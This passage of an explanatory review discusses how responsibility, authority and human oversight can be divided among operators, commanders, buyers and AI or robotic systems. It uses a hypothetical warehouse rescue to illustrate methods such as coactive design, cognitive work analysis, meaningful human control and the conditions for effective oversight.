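The method also has designers rate the reverse arrangement. The robot can pick up knocking with its microphone but cannot tell it from creaking metal, so it is rated red as performer. When the operator is the performer, the robot is rated orange as supporter, because the operator cannot judge the sound unless the robot transmits it.

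The fallen rack resembles an example that Johnson and colleagues take from earlier work by Terrence Fong. Fong's robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. That fallback needs as much thought as the question, because the warehouse operator is least likely to answer while dealing with a failing drone, and a robot that then takes the detour will miss the same strip of floor.

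Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, attach a hose to a spigot and open the valve, and drive a car. Johnson and colleagues' team came first with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up scored 39.

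The team used the ratings to decide what to work on during its nine months of preparation. Because of the delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put a lot of work into reliable walking. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not write software to do it. Neither the robot nor the operator could place the hand for grasping with full reliability, so the team supported both ways of doing it.

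The team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and having the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it during the automatic sequence. When the robot replayed the sequence one step at a time, the operator could see a failure coming but could only abort and record a new sequence. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition's five hose runs, the robot used 50 such sequences, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered from all eight.

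Winning the competition is weak evidence for the method, because its inventors were judging their own team and the teams differed in their software and their operators' skill. The grasping example controls for more of these differences, since the same team did the same task with three designs, but Johnson and colleagues do not report how often the first two failed.

The method covers support more thoroughly than responsibility. The colours rate what each agent can do, but the table has no column for who must ensure the result. A team could meet every requirement in the last column of the warehouse table and still leave it unclear who has to look at the map.

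### A graph of who can, who may and who must

IJtsma and Hargis record responsibility for each function, alongside competency and authority. They use "authority" to mean permission, unlike the papers on mismatches.

The Joint Strategy Analysis Toolkit is a model in the form of a graph, a set of points joined by links. The graph is G = (U, V, E), where the points are the set of functions U and the set of resources V, and E is the set of links. Resources can be physical things or pieces of information. Each link is an arrow that runs from a resource to a function that uses it or from a function to a resource that it changes. For example, the robot's camera angle and position are resources for the function of taking pictures, which produces another resource, the images.

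IJtsma and Hargis arrange these points in four layers. Two cover the mission, one for its resources and one for its functions. The other two do the same for coordination. For example, monitoring the robot is a coordination function that updates a coordination resource, the operator's awareness of what the robot is doing.

For each agent, a designer can mark the parts of the graph that it is able to perform, is allowed to perform and is responsible for. Overlaying these would reveal any function that an agent is responsible for but is unable or not allowed to perform. The graph would also have revealed the problem in the east bay. Declaring the bay clear uses a resource, the record of which floor the camera has covered, but no function produces that record, so no arrow leads into it.

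IJtsma and Hargis tried the model on a ground robot working with a remote operator to cross debris at a nuclear plant after an earthquake. The robot had authority over five functions, including driving, and the operator over four, including pointing the camera. They shared authority over three more: planning the path, locating obstacles and working out the robot's exact position. The designers wanted to know how to divide these three.

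The study compared the options by modularity, which measures how well the agents' roles match the natural clusters in the graph. Modularity is usually the share of links that fall inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. A high value means that each agent mostly uses information it produces itself, so the two should need less coordination. Two divisions tied for the best value, 0.082. In one, the operator performed all three functions. In the other, the operator located the obstacles and the robot, and the robot planned the path. The worst value, −0.163, came when the operator planned the path and the robot did the other two functions, so the person had to plan from information that the machine held. A designer might well choose this division, since planning looks like a job for human judgement.

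They then simulated the crossing 135 times, varying how far ahead the team planned and how old the planned path could be before someone had to update it. With a 20-second limit, for example, the program updated a 25-second-old path before the robot chose its next waypoint, along with any outdated information the planning needed. When the path became too old, the robot drove into unsafe ground. Planning further ahead reduced how often the robot and the operator had to exchange information. An operator watching three machines would therefore benefit from a robot that can see further.

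The simulated robot and operator acted instantly and made no mistakes. IJtsma and Hargis defend this by arguing that a way of working together that strains a perfect team will certainly strain a real one. But a real team may still struggle with a plan that a perfect team can handle, so the model is better for rejecting plans than for approving them. The model has not yet been validated in practice, and the example has only one person and one robot. The example uses competency and authority but not responsibility, so nobody has yet shown what responsibility adds when designers use the model.

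### Several plans can pass

The requirements rule out many plans for the east bay. The plan in the original story fails because the operator was overloaded and did not know about the duty to check coverage. Making the commander responsible for watching the robot also fails, because the commander is running the whole site. Making the robot's software responsible fails as well. Feigh and Pritchett hold that people cannot delegate responsibility to automation, because it does not worry about consequences and has no motive to meet its obligations.

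At least three plans survive:

- One operator runs the machines one after another and checks the track before moving on.
- Two operators divide the machines, and the one with the robot is responsible for coverage.
- One operator runs all three machines, with drones that land themselves when a battery fails and a robot that waits for an answer at every obstruction.

The first plan is slow, and someone under the rubble may not survive the delay. The second takes a trained person away from another search. The third relies on software that has to work in dust and darkness. The requirements do not establish which plan is best, so a commander would have to choose by weighing time, staff and risk.

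The requirements can also conflict. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh expect trade-offs among their eight measures and want designers to consider them together, but someone must still decide what matters most. In the flight-deck simulation, the division of work with no mismatches had the most interruptions. Some requirements also lack a threshold. For example, an allocation should need only "reasonable" teamwork, but two planners could disagree about whether 40 messages an hour is reasonable.

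Ijtsma and colleagues write that authority and responsibility need not always coincide. When a robot searches and its operator is responsible for the search, the operator has a reason to check the result. Having the operator both steer the robot and check the search removes this mismatch, but it also removes the independent check. A mismatch is worth keeping when the responsible agent has the time, information and permission to check the result properly.

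Feigh and Pritchett could fairly reply that they promised only minimum conditions, and they explicitly do not propose a method for choosing among allocations. Their list is useful for eliminating bad plans early, while they are still easy to change. But the support for it is mostly indirect. The five requirements come from a review of earlier work and from reasoning about the causes of its findings. The simulations had their main assumptions built in, and none of these studies compared teams that met all five requirements with teams that did not.

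### Declaring the bay clear

On this view, the robot's software should not be responsible for the declaration, even if it measures the coverage. That leaves the operator and the commander, but neither is currently fit to make the declaration. The operator has too much to do and no control over the excavator, and the commander has only heard "search complete".

Designers can fix either assignment. If the commander declares the bay clear, the operator must first send the robot's track laid over the drone's map, with all gaps and equipment faults marked, and the commander must have time to read it and be able to order another pass. If the operator declares it clear, the operator needs permission to hold back the excavator and someone else to fly the drones during the final check. Both arrangements match responsibility to ability, authority and support, so there is no reason under this view to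 prefer one.

In both cases, the person who makes the declaration also needs to know the thermal detector's miss rate. That figure may have to come from the company that built the detector, which is not one of the five agents whose abilities, authority and support the team has been matching.

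## Placing responsibility across the whole organisation

In the sociotechnical view, people, equipment and organisation form one work system. Responsibility for its results belongs to roles throughout the system, including buyers, planners, maintainers and managers, as well as to whoever is beside the machine. Long before the warehouse collapsed, for example, the company that built the thermal detector decided what kinds of bodies to test it on. One person at the rescue service bought a robot that reports "complete" at the end of its route, another planned a shift with one operator for three machines, and a technician passed an ageing drone battery as fit to fly. Any of these choices could lead to a survivor's death, and none of these people is at the site.

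*Function allocation in complex systems* describes placing responsibility across the whole organisation as a move from microergonomics, which deals mainly with individual tasks, to macroergonomics, which deals with the design of the whole system. Under this approach, designers would allocate work openly, support their choices with evidence, discuss them in terms of risk and revise them by working through scenarios. The idea predates rescue drones, as researchers built and tried a sociotechnical method for dividing work in the 1990s.

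### Blaming whoever is nearest

In Britain's Post Office scandal, an organisation held the wrong people responsible. The Post Office's computer system, Horizon, produced accounting errors, and the company accused subpostmasters, who ran its branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting. More than 700 convictions have since been overturned. *What can the Post Office 'Horizon' scandal teach about Artificial Intelligence deployment?* (2025) identifies severe technical shortcomings and confirmation bias in the company's decisions to prosecute, neither of which subpostmasters could have corrected.

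People who operate safety-critical AI systems can end up in a similar position. *What's my role?* (Ryan Conmy, Habli and Al-Qaddoumi, 2023) calls such an operator a "liability sink", a person who absorbs blame for outputs that they did not create and may not understand well enough. The warehouse operator would become one if investigators considered only who was at the controls when the robot missed the strip.

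According to *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), the standard models in automation research mostly cover one person using one machine for a narrowly defined task. But in a pandemic or a wildfire, many scattered teams share equipment and networks. Field studies of hospitals, emergency services and military units have found that people step in and out of each other's jobs as conditions change, sometimes without training for them.

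That flexibility makes responsibility harder to chart, because a list of duties written in advance may be wrong within hours. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* suggests cognitive work analysis as a starting point. The method describes the limits within which people can choose how to work, instead of prescribing one sequence of steps. The paper sets aside the debate about responsible use of AI, so its argument for the method concerns how work gets done. Other researchers have extended the method to responsibility.

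### Cognitive work analysis in the warehouse

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed cognitive work analysis in 1986, and Kim Vicente codified it in 1999. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) lists its five phases, each of which answers a different question:

1. Work domain analysis: what is the system for, and what does it have to work with?
2. Control task analysis: what has to happen in each situation, and what decisions does that involve?
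3. Strategies analysis: in what different ways could the team do it?
4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis: which roles could do which parts?
5. Worker competencies analysis: what skills and knowledge does each role need?

In the first phase, analysts build a diagram called an abstraction hierarchy from documents and from reviews by experts in the work. This is a short version for the warehouse.

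| Level | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Get survivors out of the building alive |
| Values | Leave nobody alive under the slabs, keep the searchers safe, lose little time |
| Functions | Establish which floor the team has searched, tell people from other warm objects, decide when lifting can start |
| Processes, meaning what the equipment does | Photograph floor, sense heat, pick up sound |
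| Equipment | Robot, two drones, radios, excavator |

Moving up the hierarchy from any entry shows why it is there, and moving down shows how the team achieves it. The thermal camera, for example, senses heat, which helps the operator tell people from other warm objects, so that nobody alive remains under the slabs. DST Group, the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, has a similar hierarchy for a military air mission, with sensors at the bottom, identifying entities in the middle and preserving human life among the values.

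Values can conflict. The robot saved time by going round the fallen rack but left some of the floor unsearched, and nobody had decided that this was acceptable. Baber and colleagues count respect for the team's values as part of a teammate's trustworthiness. In their maze, an agent has integrity if it violates none of those values, whether it is pursuing its own goals or the team's.

The level at which planners allocate work also matters. In the maze, Baber and colleagues allocated actions on objects, such as collecting a token. They note that Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues had earlier allocated broader functions in *Using cognitive work analysis to explore activity allocation within military domains*, a study of software for planning helicopter missions. Planners could also allocate values.

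In the warehouse, a plan at the level of processes might assign the robot to photograph the east bay. The robot finishes that job when it has taken its pictures, even if a strip is missing. A plan at the level of functions might make the operator responsible for establishing which parts of the floor the team has searched, so the missing strip is the operator's unfinished work. A plan at the level of values might make the commander responsible for ensuring that no survivors are left under the slabs. This identifies who cares about the result, but not what the commander should do with one robot and a failing battery.

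In the second phase, analysts draw a chart with functions down the side and situations across the top. DST Group's chart covers an aircraft's trip from the hangar to the target area and back, with rows for functions such as navigating and identifying targets. Analysts can also draw a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing something and acting on it. Hart, Steane and colleagues applied one to search and rescue with drones in *Using the Decision Ladder to understand human decision-making processes*. In their case, a payload operator searches live video by eye for hazards and signs of life. If software labelled the warm spots in the warehouse, the operator would start near the end of the ladder, after the steps where a person might have noticed something odd.

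In the fourth phase, analysts return to the chart, give every role a colour, and shade each cell with the colours of the roles that could do the work there. This version for the warehouse uses names instead of colours.

| Function | Before the call-out | Machines searching | Excavator lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish which floor the team has searched | Buyer, who specifies what "complete" means | Operator | Nobody |
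| Tell people from other warm objects | Detector's maker, who tests it | Operator | Operator, if a drone is still flying |
| Keep the drones flying | Technician | Operator | Operator |
| Hold back the excavator | Planner, who writes the rules for lifting | Commander | Commander, excavator driver |

A chart that started when the team reached the site would leave out the column about what happens before the call-out. In the last column, the operator might see a new warm spot while the excavator is lifting, but only the commander and the driver can stop the machine. The operator therefore needs a quick way to reach them.

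A person, robot or drone that can act in a cell does not necessarily have a duty to act there. DST Group narrows the possibilities with criteria that include compliance, safety and reliability, but planners still have to choose among the remaining roles. Jenkins and colleagues observed that military studies had given much less attention to the fourth phase, the one closest to responsibility, than to the first two.

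### Decisions made far from their consequences

In *Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues use a description of this kind to find where responsibility for the consequences of actions might lie. They look for decision points, such as the robot's detour, and responsibility points, where an agent recognises what its choice could lead to. Applying the same search to the whole organisation reveals several more decision points.

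| Decision point | The choice | What could follow | Who could identify this in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the detector | Test it on people standing up, or also on people lying under dust | It misses an unconscious survivor | The maker's test engineer |
| Buying the robot | Accept "complete" at the end of the route, or require a report of gaps | The commander clears floor that nobody has searched | The buyer, if a commander reviews the specification |
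| Planning the shift | Send one operator or two | Nobody checks coverage during an emergency | The planner |
| Releasing the drone | Fly the ageing battery or replace it | The battery fails and distracts the operator in mid-search | The technician, if someone explains how many machines the operator runs |
| Passing the fallen rack | Go round, push through, or stop and ask | A strip of floor goes unsearched | The operator, if the robot stops and asks |

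Several entries in the last column are conditional. The technician knows about the battery and the planner knows how busy the operator will be, but neither alone can foresee the accident, so the rescue service has to combine what they know before the drone leaves the depot. At the fallen rack, the software can choose a route but can't understand what is at stake, so either the programmer must think through the consequence when writing the detour rule or the operator must do so on the day.

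Someone who can identify a consequence does not necessarily have a duty to prevent it. The technician may foresee exactly what the battery will do but have no replacement and no permission to ground the drone. A responsibility point therefore shows planners where a duty could work, but they must still assign the duty and check that its holder has the ability, authority and support to carry it out. Waterson and colleagues illustrate their approach with example experiments and end with a list of open questions, so it is an early proposal.

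Interviews can show whether people recognise these points in practice. In the critical decision method, researchers take an experienced person back through a past incident. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian harm in military teams that include AI, adds questions about responsibility to this method. Researchers would ask operators at which decision points they did or did not feel responsible, and where they felt free to apply their own considerations. The answers might also help predict how a later review would assign responsibility.

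A feeling of responsibility can mislead, because the warehouse commander could feel entirely responsible for the bay without knowing about the missing strip. But if the plan makes the operator responsible for coverage and the operator says in an interview, "I thought the robot did that", the service has found a fault it can fix before the next search.

### The highway maintenance case

Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, rule out giving responsibility to the AI system. They argue that work on "responsible AI" often concentrates on how developers design a system, while the more pressing need is for organisations using it to predict who will be responsible for the outcomes. They want organisations to design human oversight into the whole work system. Human oversight means monitoring a machine at work and having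 the power to step in to reduce risk.

Baber, Salmon and Waterson examine a team of people and an AI system involved in scheduling highway maintenance. They place the AI system at the levels of processes and functions in the abstraction hierarchy, above ordinary tools such as a wall planner, which sit with the equipment at the bottom. By operating at those levels, the system influences the values. For example, a schedule that closes a lane on a Friday afternoon puts the condition of the road ahead of drivers' time, even if nobody meant to make that choice.

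People therefore need new tasks. The organisation can add these to an existing role, for example by having whoever manages road traffic also cover maintenance scheduling, or it can create a new role, such as a highway engineer who works with the AI system and confirms its schedule. A new role may need extra coordination with the others.

Baber, Salmon and Waterson present two possibilities: extending the traffic manager's role or using a separate engineer. The choice depends on the organisation. Extending the role needs fewer people, but it may overload someone who is already busy when roadworks go wrong. A separate engineer has time to check, but must then persuade the traffic manager to act on the result.

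The robot's "search complete" message resembles the maintenance schedule. The commander uses it to decide when lifting can start, so it affects whether anyone is still under the slabs at that point, even though it looks like an instrument reading. The rescue service could make the operator responsible for confirming the search, or appoint a search coordinator whose only job is to confirm it.

### Whether a person can do the job that is left

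In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) doubt that confirming a machine's schedule is manageable. As an AI system improves, its remaining errors become harder to notice. A language model's mistakes, for example, go from obvious nonsense to plausible errors. The supervisor also has to judge a system that uses a model they do not understand and has processed more data than a person could. Zinsli and colleagues conclude that people are not suited to supervising such systems and bearing responsibility for their recommendations.

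That is a serious objection to the engineer who confirms the schedule, and to the search coordinator. Zinsli and colleagues respond by designing the human role before anyone designs a screen. They are developing their method in a European research project on electricity, railway and air traffic networks, and it has three steps:

1. Describe how people do the task now, from observation and from interviews with experienced staff. Record each subtask, the knowledge it takes and how people acquire that knowledge.
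2. For each subtask, list what an AI system could do to support the person and what it could do in the person's place. Write down what the person's job would become, rate that job against a set of criteria, and change the plan until the job is psychologically sound.
3. Design the interface and the way the person and the system work together.

The order matters because a good interface cannot make up for a job that no person could do. A project team of experts in the work, human factors specialists and AI experts carries out all three steps and can go back to an earlier one. Zinsli and colleagues define two criteria for the second step, each with three ratings.

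| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: does the person keep using what the subtask requires? | Rarely applies it | Applies it occasionally and irregularly | Applies it continuously and reinforces it regularly |
| Learning: can the person gain new knowledge from the work? | Gains little concrete experience | Gains experience and forms ideas, but rarely tests them | Gains experience, reflects on it and can test improvements in practice |

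The same project also produced criteria for motivation, which Hamouche and colleagues published separately in 2025. Teams can add other criteria, including established ones for job design.

Zinsli and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented company that installs heating and ventilation. Its staff spend a lot of time preparing quotations and do not use past ones because there are too many to read. In one plan, an AI system analyses the data for each new project and produces the requirements. This plan does badly on the knowledge criterion because staff who no longer study the building cannot tell whether the requirements are right. They would also stop learning what they need to choose a heating system, which is the next subtask. In that subtask, the AI system does better in a supporting role. Staff propose the options and form their own hypotheses about each, and the AI system lists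 evidence for and against.

The final design has no AI support for analysing project data. This protects the staff's expertise, but the company bought an AI system partly because quotations were going unread, and it still has nobody to read them. A partial solution, such as software that finds three similar past projects and leaves the analysis to the staff, might have met both aims. The example shows how easily a team can satisfy criteria about the person and overlook the work.

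In the warehouse, the operator who judges every warm spot would rate high for knowledge. The rating for learning depends on whether the operator finds out if those judgements were right. A crew digs wherever the operator decides that a spot is a person, so the operator soon learns of any mistake. But nobody digs if the operator decides that the spot is a pipe, so a mistake there may never be discovered. To raise the rating, the service would have to compare each search with what the excavator later uncovers and tell the operator the result.

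Parasuraman and colleagues already had designers check whether automation would erode a person's skills. The learning criterion also protects people who never had the skill, such as an operator who joins after the software arrives. The evidence is thin so far, because the only worked example is fictitious and the project is still evaluating the method. The ratings have no pass mark, so each team must decide whether "medium" is good enough for work that can kill someone. Neither criterion covers who holds the duty.

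### If everyone is responsible

The buyer, the planner, the technician, the detector's maker, the operator and the commander now each hold some of the responsibility for the east bay. A critic could reply that when responsibility is divided this way, nobody ends up holding it. Each of the six may assume that another has the important part, and after a death each can blame the other five. The claim by Baber and colleagues that the whole collective shares accountability is particularly open to this objection, because it leaves each member's duties undefined.

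Sommerville studied a hospital in which finding beds for patients depended on several roles. The bed manager was responsible for making sure every incoming patient got a bed. An admissions secretary allocated the beds using a database, and ward nurses updated the database when patients left. The database was rarely accurate. Nurses put patients before record-keeping, and sometimes deliberately left a free bed off the system to protect someone whose planned operation might otherwise be cancelled.

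The arrangement still usually worked well enough. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager took the job back, telephoned the wards and, if necessary, walked round the hospital looking for one. She had been a nurse, knew why the records were wrong and discussed each bed with the ward before releasing it. Three roles shared the work, but one person was responsible for the result and could step in when the others' work fell short.

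The hospital is a better model for the warehouse than collective accountability. The organisation can spread duties across many roles, provided that each duty has a definite holder. *What's my role?* builds its models from the formula "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)", and adds the tasks and resources that go with each responsibility. "The technician is responsible for a drone battery failing in flight" fits this formula, but "Everyone is responsible for safety" does not, because it leaves the actor unidentified and the occurrence vague. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025) offers a graphical notation for the networks that such statements form when many people and organisations are involved with one system.

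Some of the faults that Sommerville looks for in these networks occur when a responsibility has too many holders or too few. If the operator and the commander both believe that they are checking coverage, but one uses the robot's track and the other uses the drone's map, the team may have two different accounts of the same floor. If only the operator can read the track, nobody can take over the duty when the operator is hurt. Sommerville calls the first fault duplicated responsibility and the second responsibility fragility. Both are easier to see on a chart of the whole organisation than on one operator's task list, so a wide view can help prevent the confusion that the critic expects.

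The objection is stronger where the holders work for different organisations. Even in the hospital, where they worked in the same building, the manager in charge of bed allocation could not give orders to the nurses, who reported to a different director. The rescue service cannot order the detector's maker to test on people lying under dust. It can write the requirement into a contract, but Sommerville warns that such contracts are often poorly defined or entirely implicit, and that people usually turn to the law to settle the gaps only after something has failed. Legal duties on organisations may fill some of these gaps, but a chart alone cannot make an organisation meet its responsibilities.

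### Clearing the bay

By the time the commander considers the east bay, most of the people who affect the decision have already done their part or failed to. The sociotechnical view therefore treats the declaration as the last of a series of duties:

- The detector's maker has reported how often the detector misses a person lying still under dust.
- The buyer has made sure that "complete" means the robot has left no gap.
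- The planner has provided enough people for someone to check coverage while a drone is in trouble.
- The technician has replaced the ageing battery or warned the operator about it.
- A search coordinator, who flies nothing during the search, has compared the robot's track with the drone's map.
- The commander has read the coordinator's report, declares the bay clear and releases the excavator.

Baber, Salmon and Waterson's argument points to a new role, the coordinator. To meet the criteria of Zinsli and colleagues, the service should rotate its operators through this role, because someone who only reads reports will gradually lose the knowledge needed to question them. If a small service has nobody to spare, the operator will have to land the drones before checking the track, and the planner will have to allow for the delay.

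If someone has not carried out one of the earlier duties, the commander needs to know before deciding. For instance, if the maker has not supplied a miss rate, a thermal scan that finds nobody is weak evidence, and the commander should order a second search with microphones or dogs. If a survivor dies anyway, an inquiry can use the list to see where the failure began. The list does not settle which of these people or their employers must explain the death.

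## Keeping a named person answerable

After a death in the east bay, the family and the inquiry would want a person to explain it. The fourth view, which comes from ethics and law, is based on that demand. Its supporters hold that some decisions must be traceable to a person, however well a machine performs, because a machine cannot defend its choice, admit a mistake or accept a penalty.

Suppose trials showed that software wrongly cleared one bay in a thousand and experienced commanders wrongly cleared five. Giving each function to whichever side performs it better would assign the declaration to the software. Anyone who insists on a named person has to explain why four more mistakes per thousand bays are acceptable. One reply is that the commander can follow the software nearly every time, without redoing its work, and still answer for following it, provided the commander understood what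 relying on it meant. Most of the work behind this view tries to specify what the commander must understand.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates in the 2010s about autonomous weapons. Many participants agreed that people should keep control of such weapons but disagreed about what would make the control meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, restate for any system in which people and AI work together:

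- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what it may cause.

A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury moves with the temperature and not with the humidity. In the warehouse, the reason that matters is that someone may be alive under floor the robot has not seen. The "search complete" message depends on the robot's position instead, so it tracks the wrong thing even though nothing is broken.

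Tracking requires a machine to respond to people's reasons, even when that means disobeying a command. An excavator that will not start while the coverage map has a gap does not obey the driver, but it responds to the reason for the search. By this test, it is under more meaningful control than one that does whatever the driver commands.

The original plan also fails the tracing condition, which requires one person to understand both what the "complete" message means and the danger of acting on it. The programmer understands the message but doesn't know that an excavator starts because of it. The commander knows what an excavator does to a person under a slab, but not what the message means. A ten-minute briefing would give the commander the missing knowledge.

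However, one person in the chain is enough to satisfy the condition, and that person could be an engineer at the robot's maker who has never heard of this warehouse. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore go further than the original theory and ask for understanding from everyone who makes a morally important decision about the system's design, deployment or use.

### Four properties and four questions

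An engineer cannot design a system from the two conditions alone, so *Meaningful human control* uses them to derive four properties that a system should have. It illustrates each property with an automated car and with software that scores job interviews.

The first property concerns where the system should operate. Car makers define an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic in which they intend automated driving to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary, just as a hammer can serve as a weapon but ought not to. Engineers can enforce technical limits with geofences, or with protection that stops a pilot from commanding a manoeuvre outside an aircraft's safe range. Moral limits stay blurred because people disagree about them, so people must decide when to depart from them, and they may decide that a machine has no place in some situations. The thermal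 detector can label warm spots among pipes that a fire has heated, but people must decide separately whether anyone should rely on it there to rule out survivors.

People and machines also need compatible models of the task, each other's limits and who is in control. If a driver believes the car is steering while the car treats the driver as steering, nobody is steering. The researchers recommend coactive design, which Johnson and colleagues used for their humanoid robot, to find out which models each side needs.

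The third property is a proportion between ability, authority and responsibility, which the researchers take from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have permission to control, and they should have permission to control only what they are able to. A manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs the software's list has authority without the ability to use it well. Machines can have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only people have. Some person must therefore be responsible for whatever a robot is able and allowed to do.

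The last property is that machine actions and human decisions are linked in two directions. The forward link means that a person who makes a decision with moral consequences knows at that moment that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. The backward link means that an investigator can start from any outcome and readily find the human decisions that led to it. A log of the robot's movements shows that it turned left at the fallen rack, but the backward link also requires a record of who wrote the detour rule, who accepted it and what they knew about its use.

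Each property becomes a question that a planner can put to a proposed assignment.

| Property | Question for the planner | Answer for the original warehouse plan |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | In which conditions may the team rely on the machine's result, and who decides when to go beyond them? | Nobody has set any conditions. |
| Compatible pictures | Do the machine's messages mean the same to the people who act on them as they do in its software? | No, because "complete" has two meanings. |
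| Ability and authority in proportion | Can the person who must answer for the result tell when it is wrong, and stop what follows? | The commander can stop the excavator but cannot see the gap. The operator could find the gap but cannot stop the excavator. |
| Linked actions | Whose decision is behind each automatic action, and did that person know what it could lead to? | The programmer's, made without any thought of an excavator. |

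All four answers are bad, and each suggests a fix. The properties have not been tested in practice, though. The car and the hiring software are hypothetical examples, and nobody compared systems with the properties to systems without them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the properties necessary but not sufficient, treat each as a matter of degree, and do not say how much is enough. They also point out that people in full control of a system can use it to do wrong.

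### What an overseer needs

A planner who wants a person to answer for a machine usually has that person watch it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues ask when such watching does any good. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk and derive four conditions that the overseer must meet:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that everyone ignores by default, gives only the appearance of influence. The warehouse operator can halt the robot but has no such power over the excavator.
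- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and the action that would reduce it. This need not be perfect knowledge. The operator would need to see the missed strip while there was still time to send the robot back.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove this condition, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
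- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the other three and use them to do harm.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So a planner cannot make someone morally responsible just by naming them in the plan. If the operator had no way of learning about the strip, the operator was not morally responsible for it, whatever the plan said. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility may follow other rules.

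They also list sixteen things that help or hinder an overseer, sorted into the design of the system, the person and the surroundings. Several would change the warehouse plan. A commander who must free the excavator for the next bay has a motive to find this one clear, and that conflict can distort the commander's intentions. Having to explain one's actions can make a person more attentive, but an operator who must file a report only after overruling the software may stop overruling it, so the service could require a short report either way. People who see a machine's answer first also tend to notice whatever fits it, so a search coordinator could mark the missed floor on the map before looking at the software's figure. Making people think first seems to reduce this effect, although they tend to like it less.

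Sterz and colleagues take seriously the criticism that human oversight does not work. Critics, in particular Ben Green, who examined 41 policy documents from around the world, find little evidence that people reliably catch a system's errors. People accept some bad outputs and overrule some good ones. It is also ironic to buy a system because it outperforms people and then ask people to correct it. Zinsli and colleagues, who approach the question through job design, have similar doubts.

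The evidence is mixed. In one promising arrangement, the machine offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. A single answer goes through automatically, and a person chooses when there are several. On certain tasks, people choosing from such a set did better than people choosing freely. The thermal detector could send the operator only the spots that might be either a person or a pipe, which would allow more time for each. This would not help with floor the drone never flew over.

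The four conditions are a conceptual proposal. Sterz and colleagues say that finding out which measures support which condition will take a good deal of empirical research.

### Whether a harm can have nobody to answer for it

If the named overseer does not meet the conditions, it may seem that nobody is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make this a general problem. People normally trace a machine's error to its designer, owner or user, who set the limits of what it could do. A machine that learns from experience can act in ways that none of them determined. He thought society must either accept harms that nobody can answer for or stop using such machines.

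Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmers cannot fully predict or control the weapon, the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine what it does, and the weapon itself cannot suffer punishment, so nobody could fairly be held responsible.

"Responsible" has several meanings in this dispute. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reviews a European Commission report on automated vehicles that distinguishes five possible responsibility gaps.

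| Gap | What is missing | What it would mean in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to explain the harm in public | Nobody can tell the inquiry why the strip went unsearched. |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Everyone acted reasonably and the person still died. |
| Compensation | Someone to pay for the harm | The family has no one to claim from. |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent the harm | Nobody had to make sure that the search covered the whole floor. |
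| Virtue | People who are disposed to take responsibility for machines | The operator thinks that the robot's gaps are the robot's business. |

The gaps can occur separately. When the commander forgot to instruct the operator, the plan had an obligation gap, but the commander could still explain the mistake. An insurance fund could pay the family even if no one was to blame. A planner can do the most about the obligation gap, because closing it only requires giving someone the duty, and the means to fulfil it, before the search starts.

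Some philosophers would hold the machine itself responsible when no person can be. Christian List compares some AI systems to companies and other group agents, which people already hold responsible. The comparison is weaker for a rescue robot, because a company can pay from its own assets, change its policy after criticism and have its directors appear before an inquiry. The robot can do none of these things. The same objection applies to the share of accountability that Baber and colleagues would give a drone.

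Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that if investigators can trace the harm to people, those people are responsible. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. He may be right about blame, but his argument does less for a family that wants an explanation, and it gives planners no reason to leave a duty unassigned.

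### Robots as junior partners

Sparrow's argument by elimination assumes that the machine acts independently. Nyholm (2017) rejects that assumption in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. He grants that an automated car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues goals by responding to its surroundings, follows rules while doing so, and defers to people who can stop it or take over. But it is not a responsible agent, because it cannot understand criticism of its conduct and then defend or change that conduct.

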